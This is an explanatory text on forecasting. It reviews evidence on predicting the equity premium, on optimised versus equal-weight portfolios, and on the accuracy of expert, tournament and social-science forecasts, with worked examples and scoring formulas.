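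Many economists thought they could predict returns better than the historical mean does. Their best-known variable is the dividend-price ratio, the past year's dividends divided by the share price. If a 100-dollar share pays 2 dollars in dividends, when such shares used to pay 4, then either dividends will grow unusually fast or future returns will be low. In the 1980s, several studies found that low ratios tended to come before low returns. Other researchers used company earnings, interest rates, inflation or the amount of new shares that companies issue. In 2001, Martin Lettau and Sydney Ludvigson wrote that economists widely accepted that such variables predict returns.

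### The regression and its score

The usual test fits this equation:

premium(t) = a + b × x(t − 1) + error(t)

Here x is the predictor, such as the dividend-price ratio at the end of the previous year. The historical mean is the same equation with b set to zero. The score is

out-of-sample R² = 1 − (model's mean squared error / historical mean's mean squared error)

This is a skill score with the historical mean as its reference, and it is negative whenever the model has the larger squared error. Suppose the dividend-price ratio is low and a model predicts poor returns for three years:

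| Year | Actual premium | Historical mean | Model | Squared error, mean | Squared error, model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 6% | 1% | 196 | 361 |
| 2 | −10% | 6% | 2% | 256 | 144 |
| 3 | 15% | 6% | 3% | 81 | 144 |
| Total | | | | 533 | 649 |

For simplicity, the historical mean stays at 6 percent. The out-of-sample R² is 1 − 649/533, or −22 percent. The model's forecast was closer than the historical mean in the year the market fell, but this gain was smaller than the accuracy it lost in the two good years.

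### Seventeen variables

Welch and Goyal ran this test on 17 published predictors. They began forecasting twenty years after each variable's data began, and refitted the equation every year. Fifteen of the 17 had larger errors than the historical mean. Business investment relative to the capital stock had a slightly smaller error, but its R² turned negative when adjusted for the number of fitted coefficients. The only predictor that clearly beat the historical mean was the share of stock in all the new stock and debt that companies issue.

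The table gives adjusted R² in percent for six of the variables.

| Variable | In-sample | Out-of-sample, all years | Out-of-sample, 1976–2005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dividend-price ratio | 0.5 | −2.1 | −15.1 |
| Earnings-price ratio | 1.1 | −1.8 | −6.0 |
| Companies' book value relative to market value | 3.2 | −1.7 | −29.3 |
| Investment relative to capital | 6.6 | −1.8 | −18.0 |
| Net share issues relative to market value | 8.2 | −5.1 | −8.6 |
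| Stock as a share of new financing | 9.2 | 2.0 | −15.3 |

Lettau and Ludvigson's predictor, which compares consumption with wealth and income, seemed to do far better, with an out-of-sample R² of 16.8 percent. But they had used the whole sample, including years after the forecast date, to estimate the formula that combines the three quantities. When Welch and Goyal rebuilt the variable each year using only earlier data, its R² fell to −4.3 percent.

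Much of the predictors' earlier success came from the oil shock, when the S&P 500 index fell from 108 in October 1973 to 64 in September 1974, then recovered to 95 by the following June. Many of the models did well in those years. The dividend-price ratio had its best stretch from 1937 to 1984, and over half of its gain in that period came from the oil shock. The one clear winner also owed its success to the oil shock, and none of the models did well afterward.

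Investors would especially like to predict a crash, so the models' success during the oil shock should not be dismissed too easily as a fluke. Welch and Goyal accept this, but they doubt that economists would have been so willing to set those years aside if the models had failed in them. The models succeeded once and then did badly for thirty years, which is poor evidence of a stable relation.

Defenders of the predictors replied that out-of-sample tests are weak because they discard information that a regression on the full sample would use. An early version of Campbell and Thompson's reply, *Predicting the Equity Premium Out of Sample*, showed that a variable with a real and stable effect is quite likely to forecast badly for an extended period. Welch and Goyal answered that a weak test would produce bad forecasts early, when the equation has little data, and better ones later, whereas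 their predictors forecast better early than later. That pattern fits a changing or nonexistent relation better than a stable one that is hard to measure, although it doesn't rule out bad luck in the 1990s, when share prices kept rising despite very low dividend-price ratios.

Most of the predictors did even worse over five years than over one. Business investment relative to capital was one of the few that improved, with an out-of-sample R² of 13 percent. In 1997, the equation based on it predicted that stocks would slightly trail Treasury bills over the next five years, while the historical mean implied a large gain. Stocks did much worse than bills. But Welch and Goyal declined to endorse the variable because its 1947–2005 data contain only about a dozen separate five-year periods.

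### A little theory rescues some of the models

Campbell and Thompson (2008), in *Predicting Excess Stock Returns Out of Sample*, argued that no sensible investor would have used these regressions without changes. In the early 1930s, for example, shares were very cheap relative to earnings, which should have meant high future returns. But the slope estimated from the data available at the time was negative, so the regression predicted that stocks would do worse than Treasury bills.

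They therefore added two rules. If the slope has the opposite sign from what theory suggests, the forecaster uses the historical mean instead. If the forecast premium is negative, the forecaster replaces it with zero, because investors are unlikely to hold risky shares if they expect safe bills to earn more. With monthly data and forecasts starting in 1927 or later, these rules raised the number of variables with a positive out-of-sample R² from five of 12 to eight.

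| Variable | Monthly R², no rules | Monthly R², both rules |
|---|---|---|
| Dividend-price ratio | −0.65% | 0.08% |
| Smoothed earnings-price ratio | 0.33% | 0.43% |
| Treasury bill rate | 0.52% | 0.55% |
| Long-term bond yield | −0.19% | 0.20% |
| Net share issues | 0.34% | 0.50% |
| Consumption, wealth and income | −1.36% | 0.27% |
| Inflation | −0.22% | −0.17% |

The smoothed earnings-price ratio averages earnings over ten years, so that a single recession doesn't distort it.

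Theory can also supply the size of the slope, without a regression of past returns on past ratios. In a steady state, the expected return on shares is the dividend-price ratio plus the growth rate of dividends. If a company earns 8 percent on its capital and reinvests half of its profits, its dividends can grow by 4 percent a year. With a dividend-price ratio of 3 percent, the expected return is then 7 percent. If companies earn just the return that investors require, the expected return equals the earnings-price ratio.

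Campbell and Thompson used the smoothed earnings-price ratio in this way, with no fitted slope or intercept. The monthly R² rose to 0.97 percent, from 0.32 percent for the fitted regression, so a forecast that takes its numbers from theory beat a regression with almost no theory. The steady-state theory is false, since growth rates and required returns both change. But a false restriction can improve a forecast if it removes more estimation error than it adds bias, which is also why equal weights can beat fitted ones.

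This forecast's advantage over the historical mean shrank over time, with a monthly R² of 1.33 percent from 1927 to 1956, 0.51 percent from 1956 to 1980 and 0.01 percent from 1980 to 2005. The two rules also rely partly on hindsight, because Campbell and Thompson used the full sample to establish the expected signs. When Welch and Goyal applied both rules to their own monthly data, the R² of ten models stayed negative. From January 1992, the dividend-price ratio predicted a negative premium every month, so the rule against negative forecasts set each one to zero.

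The choice of test also matters a lot. For annual returns, the plain dividend-price regression had an R² of −2.1 percent in Welch and Goyal's main test and 5.5 percent in Campbell and Thompson's. Welch and Goyal used log returns and started forecasting in the nineteenth century, while Campbell and Thompson used ordinary returns and started in 1927. Both choices are reasonable, and a strong predictor would have done well in both tests.

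### What half a percent is worth

A monthly R² of 0.43 percent, which is an error ratio of 0.998, can be worth a lot in the stock market because an investor can adjust each month, holding more shares when the forecast is high and fewer when it is low. The same improvement would be trivial in a forecast of museum visitors.

Campbell and Thompson calculate the gain for an investor who likes high average returns and dislikes variance:

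gain in average return = (1/γ) × [R² / (1 − R²)] × (1 + S²)

The number γ measures how much the investor dislikes risk, and S is the Sharpe ratio, the average premium divided by its standard deviation. Without a predictor, the same investor earns an average premium of S²/γ. The proportional gain from using the predictor is therefore roughly R²/S², so whether an R² is large depends on S².

In monthly data since 1871, the Sharpe ratio S of stocks was 0.108, which makes S² about 1.2 percent. A predictive R² of 0.43 percent therefore raises the average premium the investor earns by about 36 percent. For an investor with a risk aversion γ of 3, the gain is 1.7 percentage points a year.

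Part of the extra return compensates the investor for taking more risk. The formula also lets the investor borrow without limit. Campbell and Thompson therefore repeated the exercise with stocks limited to between 0 and 150 percent of the investor's money, and subtracted an amount to account for the extra risk. Using the smoothed earnings-price ratio with no fitted numbers was then worth 1.89 percent a year from 1927 to 1956, −0.04 percent from 1956 to 1980 and 0.46 percent from 1980 to 2005. Trading costs would lower these figures.

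Welch and Goyal raise two further doubts about such gains. Some predictors with larger errors than the historical mean still appeared to make money, partly because they led the investor to hold more stocks in a period when stocks did well. Others depended on data that investors didn't yet have. One used figures for consumption, wealth and income, which the government publishes one to two months late. A version of this predictor was worth 0.06 percent a month to an investor who had the figures at once, but a one-month delay turned the gain into a loss of 0.12 percent.

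### Newer predictors

Researchers kept proposing variables after 2008. Goyal, Welch and Zafirov (2024), in *A Comprehensive 2022 Look at the Empirical Performance of Equity Premium Prediction*, tested 29 of them, from 26 papers, along with the original 17, using data to the end of 2021. More than a third of the new variables no longer had a significant relation with returns even in sample. Half of the rest forecast poorly out of sample. The test was lenient because the data included the years in which researchers had first identified the variables.

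A few variables still did reasonably well. An earlier draft of *A Comprehensive Look at the Empirical Performance of Equity Premium Prediction II*, by Welch, Goyal and Zafirov, with data to 2020, shows which ones. Accruals, the part of companies' reported profits not received in cash, had an out-of-sample R² of 16.7 percent in one annual test and 12.5 percent in another. Business investment relative to capital, which had failed narrowly in the first study, had an R² of 2.3 percent with quarterly data. The one variable that had clearly succeeded in the first study now had a negative R² in both annual tests.

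Accruals may be a real exception, but they give only one observation a year. Anyone who tries 46 variables over several horizons should also expect a few to look good by chance. An investor in 2008 would have had to know in advance which ones to pick.

### Why the signal is so weak

Competition among investors removes most predictable patterns in returns, which also helps explain why most teams in the M6 forecasting competition lost to the simple benchmarks. Campbell and Thompson's formula implies that a monthly R² of 10 percent would add about 45 percentage points a year to the return of an investor with a relative risk aversion (γ) of 3. They conclude that the profits implied by a large R² are too high to be believable.

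Some predictability could survive competition, because investors may demand a higher return in a recession, when they can least afford a loss. A high forecast would then reflect compensation for risk. But such predictability is likely to be modest and therefore hard to estimate. By the rule for dropping a weak cue, a predictor with a true monthly R² of 0.43 percent needs about 230 months of data, or 19 years, before fitting its slope is better than ignoring it. If the relation changes every few decades, the forecaster has little time left to profit from it.

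Published predictors also tend to weaken in new data. The original relation may have been a coincidence found by trying many variables, or it may have been real until investors read the paper and traded on it. The later failures are consistent with both explanations, and in either case the predictor is less useful to investors after publication than the published results suggest.

Robert Stambaugh showed in 1999 that the regression itself can exaggerate the effect of a slow-moving predictor. Even if returns were pure chance, the dividend-price ratio would appear to predict them. In any short sample, a wandering ratio will seem to return to its average, because the researcher calculated that average from the same values. A high ratio will therefore seem to come before a fall in the ratio. Because the share price is the ratio's denominator, a fall in the ratio usually means that share prices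 have risen, so a high ratio will seem to predict high returns.

For the logarithm of the dividend-price ratio, the estimated slope is too high by roughly

(1 + 3ρ) / n

where n is the number of months and ρ is the correlation between this month's ratio and last month's. Welch and Goyal report a ρ of 0.993. With twenty years of data, a useless ratio would get a slope of about 0.017 on average. A ratio 10 percent above normal would then seem to promise an extra 2 percent a year. Correcting for this bias lowered the ratio's in-sample R² from 0.15 to 0.05 percent in their monthly data, and it didn't improve the out-of-sample forecasts.

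### Using all the variables at once

Welch and Goyal also tested two models that combine the variables, in case each contains a little information. Both forecast worse than the historical mean. A regression on all the variables, which they call the "kitchen sink", had an in-sample R² of 13.8 percent for annual returns, but its out-of-sample R² was −139 percent and its RMSE was 6 percentage points larger than the historical mean's. The other model, which each year used the combination of variables with the best forecasting record so far, had an out-of-sample R² of −22.5 percent.

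The kitchen sink model was easy to beat because it fitted more than a dozen coefficients to as few as twenty annual returns, with no penalty on large coefficients. Ridge regression, which shrinks coefficients toward zero, would have limited the overfitting. It can also fit models with more coefficients than observations. The finance researchers Bryan Kelly, Semyon Malamud and Kangying Zhou defend very large models of this kind, arguing for a "virtue of complexity" in return prediction, which Stefan Nagel and others dispute.

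The difficulty with such models is that a ridge regression's forecast is a weighted sum of the past returns it was fitted to, however many variables it has. The variables only determine the weights, mostly by how closely today's conditions resemble those of each past month. Extra variables can improve the weights, but a model with 10,000 variables and twelve months of data still combines only twelve returns.

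Forecasting thousands of individual shares instead of one index provides more data, as pooling Walmart's products did in the M5 contest. But shares tend to rise and fall together, so a thousand of them over ten years contain far less information about the market's return than a thousand separate decades would.

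## Portfolios: equal shares against optimised shares

An investor who can't forecast returns still has to decide how to divide the money. A rabbi in about the fourth century advised keeping a third in land, a third in merchandise and a third at hand. In 1952, the economist Harry Markowitz showed how to calculate the best division from the risks and expected returns of the available assets. When researchers tested his method on new data, it often did worse than equal shares.

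### How the optimiser works

Markowitz's method, called mean-variance optimisation, needs three kinds of input: each asset's expected return above the safe interest rate, its variance, and its correlation with every other asset. With 25 assets, that makes 350 numbers. The method assumes that the investor likes a high average return and dislikes variance, and it finds the holdings that maximize

expected return − (γ/2) × variance

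where γ measures the dislike of risk. The solution is

holdings = (1/γ) × Σ⁻¹μ

Here μ is the list of expected excess returns and Σ⁻¹ is the inverse of the table of variances and covariances. Dividing each holding by their total gives the share of the money that goes into each asset. For two assets with the same volatility (the standard deviation of their yearly returns) and a correlation of ρ, the formula becomes

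share of asset 1 = (μ₁ − ρμ₂) / [(1 − ρ)(μ₁ + μ₂)]

Suppose two stock funds each have a volatility of 20 percent, and their correlation is 0.9. If both have an expected excess return of 6 percent, the optimised shares are 50 percent each. If the first fund's expected excess return is 7 percent instead, its share rises to 123 percent and the second fund's falls to −23 percent. A negative share means that the investor sells the second fund short, by borrowing units of it, selling them and putting the proceeds into the first.

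These shares are correct if the inputs are, but nobody knows expected returns that precisely. After 50 years, the standard error of each fund's average return is 20/√50, or about 2.8 percentage points. The two errors partly cancel because the funds move together, but the difference in average returns still has a standard error of about 1.3 points. An investor would need 320 years of data for a true difference of one point to be twice its standard error.

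The Sharpe ratio is the average excess return divided by its volatility. If the first fund really earns 7 percent and the second 6, the optimal shares have a Sharpe ratio of 0.35 and equal shares 0.33. An investor who optimises with the two returns swapped gets 0.28, and this loss relative to equal shares is about three times the gain from optimising correctly.

Volatility is much easier to estimate than the average return. With ten years of monthly returns, we can estimate volatility to within about 1.3 points, compared with 6.3 points for the average return. Daily prices would improve the volatility estimate further, but they would barely improve the estimate of the average return, which depends mainly on the first and last prices.

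### Fourteen models, seven datasets

DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal (2009), in *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification*, tested 14 portfolio models against the 1/N rule, which puts an equal share of the money in each asset. They used seven datasets, in which the assets were mostly groups of stocks, such as American industries and national stock indexes. Each month, they fitted every model to recent data, usually the previous 120 months, and recorded what its portfolio earned the following month.

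No model was consistently better than equal shares on any of three measures: the Sharpe ratio, the certainty-equivalent return and turnover. The certainty-equivalent return is the safe return that an investor would accept in place of the portfolio. For an investor with a risk aversion (γ) of 1, a portfolio that earns 6 percent on average with a volatility of 20 percent is worth a safe return of 4 percent. Turnover is the fraction of the money traded each month.

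*1/N* (2006), an earlier draft by DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal, shows how much estimation error reduces an optimised portfolio's performance. For American stock-market sectors, the optimal portfolio chosen with hindsight had a monthly Sharpe ratio of 0.38, twice the 0.19 of equal shares. When the optimiser had only past data, its ratio was 0.08. In the international data, the share it put into American stocks ranged from about −105,000 to +32,000 percent. Such figures come from scaling the holdings to add up to 100 percent. If the formula gives holdings of 50 and −49, which total 1, scaling turns them into 5,000 and −4,900 percent.

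### Three thousand months

DeMiguel and colleagues also worked out how much data the plain optimiser needs. If the investor knows the variances and correlations and has to estimate only the expected returns, equal shares do better on average whenever

M < N / (S\*² − Sₑ²)

M is the number of months of data and N is the number of assets. S\* is the monthly Sharpe ratio of the truly optimal portfolio, and Sₑ is that of the equal-shares portfolio. The rule for dropping a weak cue has the same form, since it also compares the benefit of a correct estimate with the noise that estimating adds.

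Suppose the optimal portfolio's Sharpe ratio is 0.15 and that of equal shares is 0.12. With 25 assets, an optimiser that has to estimate only expected returns needs about 3,100 months of data, or 257 years, before it can be expected to beat equal shares. Estimating the variances and correlations too raises this only to about 3,240 months, so nearly all of the requirement comes from estimating expected returns. With parameters matched to the American stock market, DeMiguel and colleagues put the requirement at more than 3,000 months for 25 assets and more than 6,000 for 50. In their simulations, models designed to cope with estimation error needed only moderately less data.

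The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer popularised this result with the claim that optimising a portfolio of fifty funds would require about five hundred years of data. Collins quotes the claim in *The 1/N portfolio versus the optimal strategy* and considers it oversimplified. The figure depends heavily on how much optimising could improve on equal shares. If the Sharpe ratios were 0.40 for the optimal portfolio and 0.20 for equal shares, the full version of the formula would require about 320 months (27 years) of data for 25 assets, which an investor could have.

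### Was the contest fair?

*In Defense of Optimization* (Kritzman, Page and Turkington, 2010) attributes the poor results of optimised portfolios to the short windows used to estimate expected returns. The average return over the last five or ten years is often an implausible forecast, since it can imply that a boom will continue or that investors will hold risky assets for no reward. The paper reports that optimised portfolios usually beat equal shares when expected returns are estimated from longer samples.

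This is a good objection to the test, because no competent manager would enter a five-year average into an optimiser without looking at it. But even fifty years of data are too few to rank funds with similar returns. For a fund with 20 percent volatility, the standard error of the average annual return falls from 8.9 percentage points after five years to 2.8 after fifty.

Chris Kirby and Barbara Ostdiek argued in 2012 that optimised portfolios did worse than equal shares largely because of the test's design, which focused on portfolios with extreme positions and very high turnover. In their own tests, mean-variance optimisation often beat equal shares, although trading costs could wipe out the advantage. DeMiguel and colleagues had anticipated part of this criticism in their 2006 draft. When they allowed the portfolios to include a safe asset, so that the risky shares no longer had to add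 up to 100 per cent, the results were similar.

Kirby and Ostdiek also proposed rules that trade much less. One of them, volatility timing, ignores correlations and expected returns. In its basic form, it makes each asset's share proportional to 1 divided by the asset's variance. Two funds with volatilities of 10 and 20 percent would get 80 and 20 percent of the money. *Mitigating estimation risk in asset allocation* (2016) argues that using volatilities without correlations is a good compromise between equal shares and full optimisation.

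Such rules did not help with individual stocks. CIO's *Diversification Beats Portfolio Optimization* describes a study by Mike Dickson that tested 15 techniques, including volatility timing, on American stocks from 1963 to 2013. Equal shares routinely had one of the best Sharpe ratios and some of the lowest turnover. In the abstract reproduced by Hedge Fund Alpha, Dickson attributes this to differences between the assets' Sharpe ratios that were too small for an optimiser to exploit.

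A different defence of optimisation is that investors may be able to forecast returns better than past averages do. Allen, Lizieri and Satchell, in *In Defense of Portfolio Optimisation*, find that modest forecasting ability is enough for mean-variance optimisation to pay off after trading costs. The dispute then depends on whether investors have that ability, and the poor record of equity-premium forecasts is a reason to doubt that many do. However, ranking assets against each other is a separate task, and some investors could be better at it.

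### Estimating less

Most attempts to improve the optimiser reduce what it has to estimate. The minimum-variance portfolio, for example, minimises risk without using expected returns, which amounts to assuming that every asset has the same expected return. This removes the least reliable inputs, because expected returns are harder to estimate than volatility.

A ban on short selling also helps. In the two-fund example, it changes the weights from 123 and −23 per cent to 100 and 0. DeMiguel and colleagues show that the ban has the same effect as raising the expected returns of the assets that the optimiser would otherwise sell short. Those are often the assets with the most pessimistic estimates, so the ban works as a form of shrinkage.

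Combination rules apply shrinkage to the portfolio itself, by mixing the estimated optimum with equal shares or with the minimum-variance portfolio. Lassance, Vanderveken and Vrins (2025), in *Optimal Portfolio Size under Parameter Uncertainty*, propose dropping some of the assets before mixing. An extra asset could never hurt an investor with perfect knowledge, who could give it a share of zero, but it adds errors when the inputs are estimated. For typical correlations between stocks, they calculate that the best number of assets is slightly below half the number of months of data, or somewhat under 60 for a ten-year window.

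### Recent tests after costs

Gelmini and Uberti (2024), in *The Equally Weighted Portfolio Still Remains a Challenging Benchmark*, repeated the 2009 contest with data up to 2023 and a cost of 0.5 percent on every trade. These are some of the monthly Sharpe ratios with 120-month windows:

| Rule | US sectors | US industries | Countries | US stocks grouped by size and value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
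| Equal shares | 0.219 | 0.221 | 0.092 | 0.189 |
| Optimal with hindsight | 0.486 | 0.547 | 0.273 | 0.479 |
| Mean-variance | 0.140 | 0.065 | 0.044 | 0.263 |
| Mean-variance, no short selling | 0.248 | 0.138 | 0.134 | 0.219 |
| Minimum variance | 0.184 | 0.214 | 0.148 | 0.299 |
| Minimum variance, no short selling | 0.191 | 0.239 | 0.125 | 0.220 |
| Equal risk from each asset | 0.219 | 0.231 | 0.096 | 0.196 |

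Minimum variance without short selling beat equal shares in three of the four columns but lost in the study's other two datasets. The equal-risk rule gives safer assets larger shares, so that each asset contributes the same amount to the portfolio's risk. It beat equal shares in five of the six datasets, mostly by very little.

Gelmini and Uberti count 19 cases in which a rule from the original study had a statistically significantly higher Sharpe ratio than equal shares, compared with five in 2009. They think higher market volatility since then has helped the optimised portfolios. But the 19 come from 72 comparisons at the 10 percent level, where chance alone would produce about seven, and 12 of them are in the two datasets of stocks grouped by size and value. No rule did significantly better than equal shares in every dataset.

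Their test with a growing window, which keeps all the old data, gives some support to Kritzman and colleagues. The plain optimiser's Sharpe ratio for American industries rose from 0.065 to 0.395. One rule, which shrinks expected returns toward those implied by a theory of asset prices, had a higher Sharpe ratio and certainty-equivalent return than equal shares in all six datasets, though not always by a significant margin. But with 120-month windows, the same rule had a negative Sharpe ratio in two of the datasets, so an investor would have had to choose both the right rule and the right window beforehand.

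Lassance and colleagues report the most encouraging results for optimised portfolios. They used seven datasets with about 100 assets each, windows of 120 months, and a score that subtracts trading costs and a penalty for risk. Using fewer assets scored better than using all of them in almost 90 percent of the set-ups. Portfolios built with some of their ten methods for choosing assets consistently beat equal shares. It is not yet known whether an investor could have identified those methods in advance.

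Bowei Li urges caution about any such success because researchers usually test a new rule on a handful of standard datasets, and a rule can suit those by chance. Li proposes judging rules by their combined record over many datasets instead, and applies this test to 13 rules that earlier papers had claimed were better than equal shares.

In *Revisiting Equity-Bond Diversification under Tail Risk and Structural Market Change* (2026), six optimised portfolios of exchange-traded funds all had a smaller maximum drawdown, the largest fall from a peak, than equal shares did. Some lost that advantage when trades cost up to 0.2 percent. *Certified High-Dimensional Wasserstein Robust Portfolio Optimization* (2026) tests a method that allows for the future to differ from past data by up to a chosen amount. As that amount grows, the shares become nearly equal. For 476 assets from 2021 to 2025, a moderate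 amount gave the best Sharpe ratio among the regularly rebalanced portfolios at every level of trading costs. But five years is a short test, and the best amount was known only afterward.

In practice, the number and variety of assets probably matter more than the choice of optimiser. Platanakis (2020), in *Horses for Courses*, recommends mean-variance optimisation for allocating money among asset classes and equal shares for picking stocks within them. This fits the formula for how much data optimisation needs, since a few dissimilar asset classes require fewer estimates and offer more gain from optimising than hundreds of similar stocks.

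### What equal shares assume

Holding equal shares requires no forecast of what any asset will earn. Equal shares would be optimal if all the assets had the same expected return and volatility and every pair had the same correlation. More generally, they are optimal whenever each asset's expected excess return is proportional to its covariance with the equal-share portfolio. An investor can use the rule without believing either condition if they doubt that they can estimate the differences between assets well enough to profit from them.

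Markowitz himself split his money 50–50 for another reason, according to an interview quoted in *Randomized Signature Methods in Optimal Portfolio Selection* (2023). He would have felt stupid if stocks had soared without him or crashed with all his money in them.

The rule also leaves a judgement to whoever draws up the list of assets. If a pension plan offers four stock funds and one bond fund, equal shares put 80 percent of the money into stocks. If the plan adds three bond funds, the figure falls to 50 percent, although nothing about stocks or bonds has changed.

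## Political events, social trends and individual lives

Investors find out quickly when a forecast was wrong, but political commentators can go a whole career without anyone checking theirs. The psychologist Philip Tetlock tracked experts' forecasts for almost 20 years and published the results in 2005 as *Expert Political Judgment*. According to *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014), 284 experts in the study made about 29,000 predictions on subjects such as the stability of multi-ethnic states, growth in emerging markets and the risk of war between countries.

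Commentators' forecasts are often too vague to score. A warning that a policy "might" lead to war could mean a chance of 10 percent or 90 percent. Tetlock therefore fixed the possible answers in advance. According to Collins, each question in *Expert Political Judgment* had three outcomes, and the expert rated the likelihood of each from 0 to 10, with the ratings adding up to 10. For example, an expert might rate the chances that an economy would grow by less than 1.75 percent, by 1.75 to 3.25 percent, or by more. Someone who knew nothing could rate all three outcomes as equally likely.

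Tetlock scored the answers on calibration and discrimination. A forecaster is well calibrated if events she gives a 70 percent chance happen about 70 percent of the time. She discriminates well if her probabilities separate the events that happen from those that don't. For yes-or-no events, the two are parts of the Brier score:

Brier score = b(1 − b) + calibration error − discrimination

Here b is the base rate, and b(1 − b) is the score a forecaster gets by always stating b. The other two terms come from grouping the forecasts by their stated probability. Calibration error is the average squared difference between a group's stated probability and the fraction of its events that happened. Discrimination is the average squared difference between that fraction and b.

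Suppose an expert assesses 100 governments, 30 of which fall. She gives 20 of them an 80 percent chance of falling, and 10 of those fall. She gives the other 80 a 10 percent chance, and 20 of those fall. She knows something, since governments in her high-risk group fell twice as often as the rest. But her calibration error is 0.036 and her discrimination only 0.010, so her Brier score is 0.236. That is better than the 0.25 she would have scored by giving every government a 50 percent chance, but worse than the 0.21 she would have scored by giving every government the base rate of 30 percent. If she had said 50 and 25 percent for her two groups, she would have scored 0.20, better than either.

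Tetlock's experts were overconfident too. Collins reports in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* that they forecast less accurately than simple rules that assumed the recent past would continue, and much less accurately than formal time-series models, which predict a variable from its own past and that of related variables. This agrees with Meehl's findings about formulas and clinicians, but it doesn't show that simpler forecasts are better, because the most complicated ones were the most accurate.

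Many people cite the study as proof that experts do no better than random guessing. Tetlock and his co-authors point out that it wasn't designed to elicit the best possible forecasts. He had to promise the experts anonymity, so their forecasts couldn't help or harm their public reputations. In 80,000 Hours' *Phil Tetlock on predicting catastrophes*, he says that using his book to dismiss expert opinion about Brexit is a "somewhat dangerous misreading".

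### One big theory or many small ones

The experts differed mainly in how they thought. Tetlock borrowed the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's distinction between hedgehogs, who know one big thing, and foxes, who know many small ones. Hedgehogs apply a favourite theory everywhere, while foxes combine evidence that may conflict, distrust grand ideas and change their minds more readily.

A hedgehog who believed that multi-ethnic states cannot last would have correctly predicted the breakup of Yugoslavia but wrongly predicted the breakup of Canada. He could defend the Canadian forecast by saying that Quebec almost left in 1995, or that it will leave eventually. Tetlock and colleagues list both excuses among the standard defences of forecasters whose predictions have failed. The experts with the strongest need for settled answers were especially likely to exaggerate the accuracy of their long-range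 forecasts in their own specialty.

Foxes did better on both calibration and discrimination. Caution alone could explain the better calibration, because less extreme probabilities reduce the error from overconfidence. But it couldn't explain the better discrimination, because moving every forecast closer to the base rate doesn't change how the forecasts group events. The foxes therefore seem to have known more about which events would happen. They used plenty of theory, but they averaged over several theories instead of relying on one.

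### Selected and trained forecasters

IARPA, a research agency of the American intelligence community, later gave forecasters better reasons to try by running a tournament from 2011 to 2015. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* reports that five teams and a control group answered hundreds of questions, most about events between a month and a year away. The organizers chose questions for which reasonable probability estimates lay between 10 and 90 percent.

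The Good Judgment Project, led by Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, won the tournament. In the first two years, its best method outperformed the average forecast of untrained people working alone by 60 percent, and the other teams by 40 percent. Recruiting and keeping better forecasters, training them against common biases, and having them work in teams or prediction markets each improved accuracy by roughly 10 percent. The project also put the top 2 percent of each year's forecasters into elite teams. These "superforecasters" did just as well the following year, which they would not have done if they had reached the top by luck.

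Statistical methods of combining the forecasts brought the largest gain, 35 percent over a plain average. Suppose two advisers each put the chance of an event at 70 percent, based on unrelated evidence, and each would have said 50 percent without it. Each piece of evidence supports odds of 7 to 3, so together they support odds of 49 to 9, or 84 percent. A plain average stays at 70. One standard way to correct an average m is

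combined probability = mᵃ / (mᵃ + (1 − m)ᵃ)

With a equal to 2, the formula turns 70 percent into 84 percent. If the advisers had read the same report, a should be close to 1. Plain averages are harder to beat elsewhere, but here all the forecasts are too close to 50 percent. The project's biggest improvement therefore came from applying a fairly simple formula, with only one fitted number, to human judgements.

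These results qualify Tetlock's earlier pessimism about human forecasters, but they provide little evidence about how people compare with statistical models. Tetlock and colleagues report comparisons only with the control group's average and the other research teams, not with a base rate or time-series model. A random walk would have been the obvious benchmark for a question about the price of Brent crude oil, and a count of earlier clashes could have provided a base rate for clashes between China and Japan. The project's forecasts were on the right side of 50 percent 86.2 percent of the time, which would be less impressive if always predicting that nothing would happen had been right 80 percent of the time.

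The questions also had short deadlines. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, found that accuracy fell faster as the time range lengthened on topics where expertise gave no advantage even at shorter range.

### Social scientists in the pandemic

*Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change* (Grossmann, Rotella and colleagues, 2023) reports a later pair of tournaments that did include naive forecasts. Teams of social scientists received past data on American society and made monthly forecasts for a year. The subjects included life satisfaction, political polarization, ideological preferences, sentiment on social media, racial bias, and bias about gender and careers. In the first tournament, 86 teams submitted 359 forecasts. In the second, six months later, 120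 teams submitted 546 using new data.

The naive benchmarks were the historical mean, the random walk and a straight line fitted to past values. Suppose life satisfaction stayed at 7.0 for three years, then dropped to 6.4 in April 2020. For the coming year, the historical mean would forecast about 7.0, the random walk 6.4, and the fitted line about 6.9. Choosing between them mostly means guessing whether the drop will last, as inflation forecasters had to do in 2021.

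On average, the social scientists were no more accurate than these methods, or than the pooled forecasts of 802 members of the public. Grossmann, Hutcherson and Varnum (2023) add in *The limits of expert judgment* that the scientists' forecasts were often worse than those of the simple models. In a separate study, scientists' quick guesses about the next two years were also no better than the public's, though the scientists were less confident in them.

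Errors were smaller among teams that specialized in the subject, drew members from different fields, used simpler models or relied on past data. The benefit of specialist knowledge contrasts with Tetlock's first study, where expertise raised confidence more than accuracy. But the teams chose their own methods, so good forecasters may just have preferred simple models. Assigning the methods at random, as the Good Judgment Project did with training and teamwork, would have given stronger evidence.

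The forecasts ran from May 2020 to May 2021, which limits what they can show about social science in general. All the subjects were forecast during the same pandemic, so the results are closer to one test than to half a dozen. The teams' data also included no earlier pandemic. Their theories might have done better in a calmer year, but so would the random walk, because less would have changed.

### Forecasting deaths in war

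Conflict researchers usually compare their forecasts with a naive forecast of no change. *Lessons from an escalation prediction competition* (Hegre, Vesco and Colaresi, 2022) describes a contest in which 15 teams forecast changes in deaths from wars involving governments. The forecasts covered Africa from October 2020 to March 2021, by country and by small squares on a map.

The competition's organizers have described its outcome in two ways. *The Results of a Prediction Competition* (Vesco, Colaresi and Hegre, 2022) says that the models could predict changes in deaths better than a baseline model. *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction Challenge* (Hegre, Vesco and colleagues, 2024) says that the no-change forecast beat most of the models on common measures.

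The ranking of forecasts depends heavily on the error measure, because deaths in war are rare and extremely uneven. Nobody died in 87 percent of the monthly country records. Suppose a country has a 1 percent chance of a clash that kills 120 people next month, and otherwise there will be no deaths. The correct average is 1.2 deaths, but a forecast of zero has a lower expected absolute error, as it does for Walmart products that rarely sell. A forecast of 1.2 has a lower expected squared error, but by only 1 percent. One of the contest's measures combined absolute error with a penalty for getting the direction of change wrong, and the judges set it aside because it favoured the no-change forecast so heavily.

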